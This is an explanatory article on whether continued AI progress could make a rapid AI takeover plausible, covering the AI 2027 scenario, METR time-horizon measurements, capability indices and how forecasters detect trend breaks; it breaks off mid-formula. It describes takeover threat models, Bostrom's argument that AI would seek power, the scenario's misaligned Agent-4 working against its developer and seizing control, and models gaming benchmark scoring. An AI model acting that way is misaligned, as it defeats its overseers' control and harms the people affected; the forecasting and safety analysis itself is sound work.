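# Whether continued AI progress makes a rapid AI takeover plausible, and how forecasters weigh trend breaks and bottlenecks

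## The claim that takeover is plausible if current AI trends continue

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems gain decisive control over human affairs against the will of the people affected, who can no longer reverse it. The systems might gain control through hacking, persuasion, economic power or force, and people might or might not survive. The term does not cover a government that delegates decisions to software and could still take them back, or a dictator who seizes power with obedient machines. No AI takeover has happened, but some forecasters argue that one could plausibly happen within a few years if AI keeps improving at its present rate. The best-known statement of that view is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025).

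A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and the date can depend heavily on the level chosen. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Most timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most economically valuable work, or superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Takeoff is the period from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts months or less.

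Trend extrapolation is forecasting that assumes a measured past rate of change will continue. Suppose the longest task an AI system can complete would take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every seven months. After two years, it would be about 11 hours. If it doubled every four months instead, it would be 64 hours. A trend break is a lasting increase or decrease in a trend's rate, such as a doubling time that shortens from seven months to four. A bottleneck is a scarce input that limits progress no matter how plentiful other inputs become. For example, a laboratory whose chips are all in use gains little from hiring more people to design experiments.

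### The argument in five links

With those terms the argument for a rapid takeover can run as follows:

1. **Continuation.** AI capabilities keep rising at something like their recent rate.
2. **Research automation.** The rise produces AI that can do the work of AI researchers.
3. **Speed-up.** Automated research makes AI improve faster, which makes the research faster again.
4. **Takeover.** The resulting systems could take control from people, and would.
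5. **No intervention.** Nobody stops the development, or the systems, in time.

The claim is conditional, so a person can agree that takeover would be plausible if current trends continue and still expect them not to. Continued progress would not necessarily automate AI research, because a system can score well on programming tests and still be poor at choosing which experiments to run. How much automation would speed up progress depends on how much extra research effort helps when other inputs stay fixed. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking and doubts that anyone else knows the answer.

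The takeover link requires AI systems to be both able and motivated to take control. A very capable system might have no inclination to do so. The argument therefore assumes that the systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals other than the ones their developers intended, and that those goals favour seizing power. People can choose to intervene and break the chain at any point, including long before a dangerous system exists.

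A takeover could also happen without the speed-up. AI might reach the same abilities through ordinary progress over a longer period, which would give people more time to notice and respond. The five links describe only the rapid route, so a probability for them excludes takeover by other routes.

### Where the idea comes from

The speed-up is the oldest part of the claim. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that the machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom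 discussed both the explosion and the problem of controlling such a machine in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a system with almost any final goal would have reason to acquire power as a means to that goal. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, he also classified takeoffs as slow if they last decades or centuries, moderate if they last months or years, and fast if they last minutes to days. Forecasters now often call takeoffs of several months "fast" as well.

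In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that the transition would be more gradual. A worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than a good one, and a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect, so weaker systems should transform the world before the strongest arrive. His test for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be fast by modern standards, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, while the modern economy takes around twenty years to double. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much more abrupt transition, disagrees with Christiano and thinks growth could stay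 near its usual rate until the moment AI systems act. Christiano thought the best argument against his own position was the gap between chimpanzees and humans, where a modest biological change made an enormous practical difference. He considered the analogy weak because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will select AI for usefulness at every stage.

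### What "plausible but not inevitable" means

Here, "plausible" means that each link in this chain has a substantial chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. "Not inevitable" means that no link is certain, and one failure is enough to prevent a takeover by this route. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic and are not forecasts.

| Link | Invented probability | Product so far |
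|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 70% | 70% |
| Research automation | 80% | 56% |
| Speed-up | 60% | 34% |
| Takeover | 30% | 10% |
| No intervention | 50% | 5% |

Three of the five links are more likely than not, but the combined probability of all five is still 5%. The conditional claim assumes that current trends continue, so it should leave out the 70% for that link, which gives 7%. The result also depends on the number of links. Five links at 80% each give 33%, and ten give 11%, so a sceptic can lower the result by dividing the same story into finer steps, unless the probability of each step rises to match.

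Multiplying the figures is valid only when each one is the probability of its link given that everything above it has happened. Suppose our imaginary forecaster didn't estimate the intervention figure this way and simply averaged over the ways a takeoff could go. Given the first three links, they think the takeoff is equally likely to last months or years. If it lasts months, they put the takeover link at 50% and the chance of no intervention at 80%. If it lasts years, they put them at 10% and 20%. The averages are 30% and 50%, as in the table, and their product is 15%. That is too low because both probabilities are higher when the takeoff lasts months. The correct joint probability is half of 50% × 80% plus half of 10% × 20%, which is 21%, and the total for the chain rises from 5% to 7%.

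Dependence can also lower the total. The worlds with the most dangerous systems may also have the most alarming accidents, which provoke governments to act. If the forecaster swaps the two figures for no intervention, so that the worlds with a 50% takeover link have only a 20% chance of no intervention, the averages stay the same but the total falls to 3%. A forecaster who gives five separate percentages therefore leaves out how they depend on each other, which can more than double the answer.

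Whether 3% or 7% is "low" depends on the consequences, and a takeover is by definition irreversible, so there would be no chance to learn from the first one. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts with defence planning, where governments prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They would plan for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and require preparation. That standard doesn't justify acting on every frightening scenario with a small probability, because the scenario must first be plausible, and people dispute whether AI takeover is. They also point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a probability alone about whether a given action would change it. For that purpose, the probabilities of the separate steps are more useful than their product, since a rule that slows automated research could change the probability of the speed-up, while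 better methods for checking an AI system's goals could change the probability of takeover.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work at the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next.

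The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival steals one of its models and stays a few months behind. For 2025 and 2026 the authors mostly extended straight lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 they bent the lines upward, because by then AI is doing much of the research. *AI 2027* places the milestones as follows in the ending where the race continues:

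| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

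The first and last rows are nine months apart, which is a fast takeoff by most definitions. The authors treated this pace as roughly their median guess and thought it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

The AI 2027 scenario already accounts for bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is one input among several and more of it brings diminishing returns. By June, they improve ten times as fast. AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast, since the scenario attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the growth of computing power has not sped up. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander distinguishes bottlenecks on AI progress, such as computing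 power, from bottlenecks on automating the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory. The scenario is quick largely because AI reaches superintelligence inside data centres, before regulation and factory construction can slow it down.

By September OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. Researchers find signs of this but no proof, and the Chinese project is two months behind. In the race ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model, and misaligned AI systems complete their takeover in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the company slows down and changes to a safer design, and people stay in control. Lifland and his co-authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. In episode 50 of AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that they added the slowdown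 partly so that readers would not think them more confident than they were. They also tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe takes longer than a pause of two or three months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions for it that seemed realistic.

A story with this much detail is far less likely to come true than the five links it illustrates. Lifland put the chance that AI systems would have the specific goals the scenario gives them at perhaps 10% or 20%. He said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, which doesn't require it to be probable. They also couldn't simply choose the most likely event at each step, because the story would then never include an upheaval with a 3% chance each month, even though such an upheaval is slightly more likely than not to happen over two years. In the foreword to the print edition, Kokotajlo and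 colleagues called the arrival of superintelligence by the end of the decade "strikingly plausible" but acknowledged that "much of this is guesswork".

The title of AI 2027 has caused the most confusion. It refers to the mode, the year its authors considered most likely for AGI to arrive. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, can fall much later. For example, a forecast could give AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, then 12%, 10%, 8% and 7% over the next four years, with the rest spread over later decades. The most likely year would be 2027, but the total would not pass 50% until 2031, and there would be an 85% chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

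The authors' actual forecasts were skewed in this way. Their medians at publication ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to a footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began and 2028 by publication. Lifland's was 2031. Lifland told AXRP that they kept the story's dates because moving it back a year would have meant rewriting much of it. The longer medians appeared only in a footnote until November 2025, when the authors moved the point into the foreword.

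Many readers had taken the title *AI 2027* as a confident prediction by the time AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model. Several newspapers then compared the new model's median-based dates with the year the group had previously considered most likely, which made the change look bigger than it was. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects the comparison and concedes that the group had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The group has since moved its dates again, first later and then earlier.

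## How AI capability growth is measured and projected

Forecasters who claim that AI will keep improving at its recent rate must first measure that rate. A single test works poorly because models often go from near zero to near full marks within months or a few years, after which the scores no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Two measures stay useful for longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses ability as a length of time, while the research group Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into one score. The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

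### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates.

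Next, a model attempts the same tasks six times each, inside software that lets it run commands and read the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. In symbols:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, P is one half for any β. The logarithm makes the step from one hour to two the same size as the step from ten hours to twenty.

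OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two points imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed about a quarter of the time on tasks that take a person nine hours.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model with this horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. When METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The comparison is with people new to the project, such as freelancers, who need longer than experienced colleagues would.

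### How fast the horizon doubles

In the original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models included | Original suite | Revised suite | Yearly growth, revised suite |
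|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17 times |

The interval for the whole record comes from the original suite. METR could not easily run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it combined those models' old estimates with the new ones.

Some of the difference between the two suites' results comes from the choice of tasks. The revision lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models themselves hadn't changed. METR considers the new suite better but describes the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

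Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the trend less than the horizons. If every estimate were twice too long, the horizons would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a consistent error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

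Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that all doublings are equally hard. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly got harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 stood below 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour in early 2025, so models crossed this easier range during the years used to estimate the 131-day figure. Some of that speed may not carry over to longer tasks.

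### Running out of tasks

Strong models now fail few of the tasks in METR's suite, which makes their time horizons hard to estimate. METR estimated a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, with an interval of about 3 to 12 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it estimated about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR needs many tasks that a model fails in order to find the point where it fails half the time. When only a few such tasks remain, one lucky run can change the estimate by hours.

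The long tasks also have the weakest human data. METR had timed people on only 5 of the revised suite's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is shorter than the 131 days in the January revision, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

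### Joining many tests into one scale

A capability index is one score built from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

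where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. GPT-4, which Ho and colleagues place at 1.60, would score 23% on it, and GPT-5, at 2.65, would score 88%.

Models can be compared without running every one on every benchmark. If some models have been run on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second is, which makes it possible to compare models that were run on only one of the two. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce those scores. The equation depends only on differences, so they had to choose a zero point and used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an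 older test of common sense.

On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rise was nearly linear, even though the method doesn't use release dates. The published index shows the same kind of result in rescaled units, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

Ho and colleagues also found that their capability index predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit, so a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. By their formula, a yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, a doubling about every four months. This is close to METR's figure since 2023, but it isn't independent support, because they fitted the formula to METR's horizons.

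One number can't describe a model whose strengths are uneven. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that no scale of AI capability has units known to be equal, as degrees Celsius are, so a steady line on a chart may hide progress that is speeding up or slowing down. Fithian's result is an example. A forecaster can accept this and still use the scales, provided the forecast is about something with a definite place on the scale, such as a month-long software task, and not a claim that the next model will be "twice as capable."

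### A projection from Claude Opus 4.6

To project a horizon, a forecaster counts the doublings between today's value and the target, then multiplies by the doubling time. From 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours is a factor of 13.9, or 3.8 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away. Starting in February 2026, the two rates give these dates:

| Horizon at 50% success | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
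|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 16 months: June 2027 | 25 months: March 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 32 months: October 2028 | 48 months: early 2030 |

The starting point is almost as uncertain as the rate. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 66 hours, the top of METR's interval, every date comes 11 months earlier at the fast rate and 16 months earlier at the slow one. If it was 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, the dates come 5 and 8 months later. The fast rate's own interval, a doubling every 107 to 161 days, means the horizon would reach a working year in 26 to 39 months.

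The projection has held up so far. For November 2026, the slow line gives about 33 hours and the fast line about 55, and a 40-hour working week falls between them. GPT-6 Astra came out before METR's update, so the comparison should use a somewhat earlier date, which favours the fast line. The index gives a similar result. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to 4.4 units by October 2028, which their formula converts to roughly 1,900 hours.

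Even the fast trend line reaches a time horizon of only about 100 hours by March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* projected that the doublings would keep getting faster, so that by that month AI could handle tasks that take people years. Nobody has established what horizon would be enough to automate AI research.

Reaching a year-long horizon may also be easier than it sounds. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but teams routinely split up a month of software work. If most year-long projects are bundles of shorter ones, a group of agents that can each handle 80-hour tasks might complete them by dividing up the work, and measured horizons would then grow faster than exponentially. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might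 itself take two months. METR excludes the most obvious kind of bundle by not counting a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task.

Such forecasts go out of date quickly, as Cotra's did. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. After the Opus 4.6 result, she guessed more than 100 hours. The horizon reported in November was a working week, well above her first estimate and well below her second, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

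### Reliability and messy work

A 50% success rate is enough when someone can easily check the result and try again, but it is far too low for work in which a single failure would do serious harm. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter, though they grew at a similar rate. If that continues, GPT-5's curve implies that requiring 80% success delays reaching a given horizon by about 2.5 doublings, which is 11 months at the fast rate and 16 at the slow one. Extrapolating the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of only half a minute, but METR would need many more very short tasks to measure it.

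Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and answers that a computer can score. Employees often have to work out what a client wants or whether a result is good enough. In follow-up work, METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. METR also reported in March 2026 that maintainers would not accept many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench, a popular test of software repairs. Horizons also vary by subject, and those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

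Automatic scoring affects how models improve as well as how researchers test them. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best where a computer can check the answer. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a test for changes in the rate of progress, Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics and cautioned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's November update therefore included tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test is a large part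 of AI research, so these results are directly relevant to whether rising horizons will lead to automated research.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports the widest gap between AI performance on tests and at work. Naam compared time horizons inferred from the ECI with OpenAI and Google data on tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models on 1 September, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes.

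Part of this gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil. If a tenth of all requests are impossible, a model has to succeed on nearly nine in ten of the others to reach 80%. Naam discusses this explanation and the possibility that Anthropic's models are far ahead of the ones in the comparison. A constant gap would leave the trend intact, since a horizon that starts 33 times shorter can still double at the same speed and reach any given length about five doublings later. Between June and October 2026, however, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected, which is more damaging to the projections than a constant gap. If this continues, the dates in the table above will be a poor guide to real research work, but four months at one company is a short record.

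## How analysts decide whether a trend has bent

METR's data can be read in at least three ways. The time horizon may have doubled every 196 days since 2019, with the latest models happening to fall above that trend. Or the doubling time may have fallen to about 131 days around 2023 and stayed there. These two readings put the date of a year-long horizon 16 months apart. A sceptic could also argue that growth has looked exponential only because it has not yet begun to flatten, in which case models may never reach a year-long horizon.

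### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Many processes grow quickly and then level off at a ceiling. The usual formula for them is the logistic curve, a kind of S-curve or sigmoid:

H(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and m is the midpoint, when H reaches half of L. Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula is approximately L·e^(k(t − m)), which is exponential growth at rate k.

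When the curve has reached a fraction s of its ceiling, it is a fraction s below that exponential, and its growth rate has fallen from k to k(1 − s). The table shows this for a horizon that initially doubles every 131 days.

| Share of ceiling reached | Time left until the midpoint | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 months | 132 days |
| 10% | 14 months | 146 days |
| 25% | 7 months | 175 days |
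| 50% | none | 262 days |

An S-curve at a tenth of its ceiling and doubling every 146 days would be only 14 months from its midpoint, but its doubling time would still fall inside METR's interval of 107 to 161 days.

Analysts can also learn almost nothing about the height of the ceiling from early data. If the ceiling is twice as high and the midpoint comes one doubling time later, the early part of the curve is the same. METR doesn't fit a logistic to its horizons because small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes", and because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down.

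Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), calls "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" an annoying talking point, though he accepts that it is technically true because no process can grow forever. A forecast for the next five years needs a date for the slowdown, which the slogan doesn't provide. Forecasters need evidence about what the ceiling is, such as a shortage of chips, because they can't estimate the date from the curve itself until late in the trend.

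### Scoring curves on later data

A curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits past data better, whether or not it describes anything real. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted results for models left out of the fit. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a test of machine-learning coding. It tried eight curves on each measure, from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

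Epoch first fitted each curve only to early models (for the ECI, those released up to June 2024). It measured how far the curve's predictions were off over the following six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the test. It also checked that progress did not look faster just because companies were releasing models more often.

On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the first was OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the older models and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not say what the new growth rate is. Forecasts depend heavily on which curve is right, because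 two straight lines imply a new steady pace, while a hyperbola implies runaway growth.

WeirdML results showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained their models for those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a bend harder to detect.

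Epoch's test was better at finding a speed-up than a slowdown. Only two of the eight candidate trends, those made of separate line segments, can bend downward. The other six can only stay straight or curve upward, and none of the eight levels off at a ceiling.

### A forecast of a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) also credit reasoning models with the recent gains, but expect those gains to run out. They fitted a single sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its midpoint was 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth was already slowing.

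They then split capability into two parts:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

The horizon h depends on the quality of the base model, b, and on the quality of its reasoning, r, which is zero for models that don't reason. The two γ terms are weights. Both b and r follow sigmoids over time, with fitted midpoints of 21 November 2024 for b and 6 June 2026 for r. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

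Because the parts multiply, the total can keep rising after one part levels off, as long as another is still growing. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last midpoint, although the growth rate falls as each part levels off. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line assumes that a new breakthrough will arrive whenever an old one is exhausted. Breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but that does not guarantee that they will continue.

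The numerical support is weaker than the idea. The single sigmoid had an average squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. But METR fitted its curve to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a two-minute horizon and a two-hour one. Squared error measured in minutes or hours depends almost entirely on the few newest models. Ge and colleagues also tried their two-part model with exponentials in place of sigmoids. That version includes METR's curve as a special case, when the reasoning term is zero, yet its error was eight times larger than METR's, which could happen only because the two were fitted by different criteria. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their models have more parameters and that they tested the models on the data used to fit them.

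Later models' results contradict both curves. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. GPT-5, released two months after the single sigmoid's midpoint, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so that curve's ceiling could not be much above four and a half hours, or about seven on METR's revised tasks. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The lower end of the interval was 5.3 hours, so that result alone was not decisive, but by November 2026 models were finishing tasks that take people a working week.

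The two-part model implied that models would fall below METR's seven-month doubling trend after July. Starting from GPT-5, that trend gives a time horizon of about 19 hours for November on the revised tasks, half of what METR found. Ge and colleagues could reply that a third component has begun to rise. Their model allows for that, but it would then fit any amount of continued growth and give no date for a plateau. The later ICML version of the paper has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its stated aim is still to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast.

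### Where to put the break

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, prompted the opposite argument, about whether progress had suddenly sped up. In the model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic tested for a bend in its internal capability index, the AECI. It chose three earlier models as alternative breakpoints. For each, it fitted one straight line before the breakpoint and another after it, then divided the second slope by the first. The resulting speed-ups ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) gives the slopes for the lowest and highest of these.

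| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The slope before the break is almost the same in both rows, so nearly all of the difference comes from the later line. With the break at Opus 4.6, that line depends on two models released two months apart. Moving the break to Opus 4.5 adds a third model and spreads the same jump over more than four months. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the steeper of the two later slopes would have been about a third lower.

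Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain, because most of Anthropic's benchmarks are too easy to measure the model precisely and a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could raise or lower the result. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports outside estimates that put the model roughly on trend once its score is converted to Epoch's public index. His best guess is that the result changes because Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps with tools), while Epoch's depends more on mathematics.

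### One-off jumps

A real bend in a trend can be temporary. Its cause may raise capability once, after which progress returns to its old rate from a higher level. While the rise is under way, it looks the same as a permanent change of pace.

Todd considers four explanations for Mythos Preview's result. First, it could be a fluke, or Anthropic could be catching up on an index where it had lagged. Second, Anthropic could have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which would have brought gains forward. Third, the model could have learned general skills for long tasks, in which case the faster pace should continue. Fourth, AI could already be speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd finds the first two explanations most plausible. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research.

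The main sign that Mythos Preview is larger than its predecessor is its price, which is about five times as high. To Todd, this suggests that the model is also about five times the size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models. It also cites a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that training took about 10²⁷ operations, roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend. The model might therefore have been a large step for Anthropic but not for the field.

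Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. One would expect this if Mythos Preview's size caused much of the jump. It is weaker evidence about whether AI is speeding up research, because Mythos Preview had little time to contribute to Opus 4.7.

The rapid scaling-up of reinforcement learning could also be a one-off. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training budget, a company can multiply it by ten and spend only 9% more in total. Once it takes half the budget, another tenfold increase would make training five and a half times as expensive. A method that starts small can therefore grow much faster than the budget for a year or two, but afterwards only about as fast as the budget. If reasoning models improved quickly because of this scaling-up, the faster of Epoch's two lines should eventually flatten towards the older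 rate.

Even a temporary speed-up has a lasting effect. If the horizon doubles every 131 days instead of every 196 for two years, it ends up 3.6 times longer than it would have been, which puts it about a year ahead at the slower rate. If growth then returned to the slower rate, a forecast that had used that rate throughout would still predict each horizon about a year too late.

Later releases are the best way to tell a one-time jump from a bend in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* projected what would happen if the break were permanent and near the middle of Anthropic's range. It converted the jump into an 87-hour time horizon for Mythos Preview and assumed a doubling every month, which gave about 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work. The post described this outcome as unlikely and the model as probably an outlier. METR's November figure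 of about a working week is less than half the 87-hour starting point, so the steep reading of the Mythos jump was wrong, at least for time horizons.

### Curves that speed up without limit

The forecasting model published with *AI 2027* gave 45% weight to a curve that grows faster than exponentially, with each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes τ months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, then n doublings take

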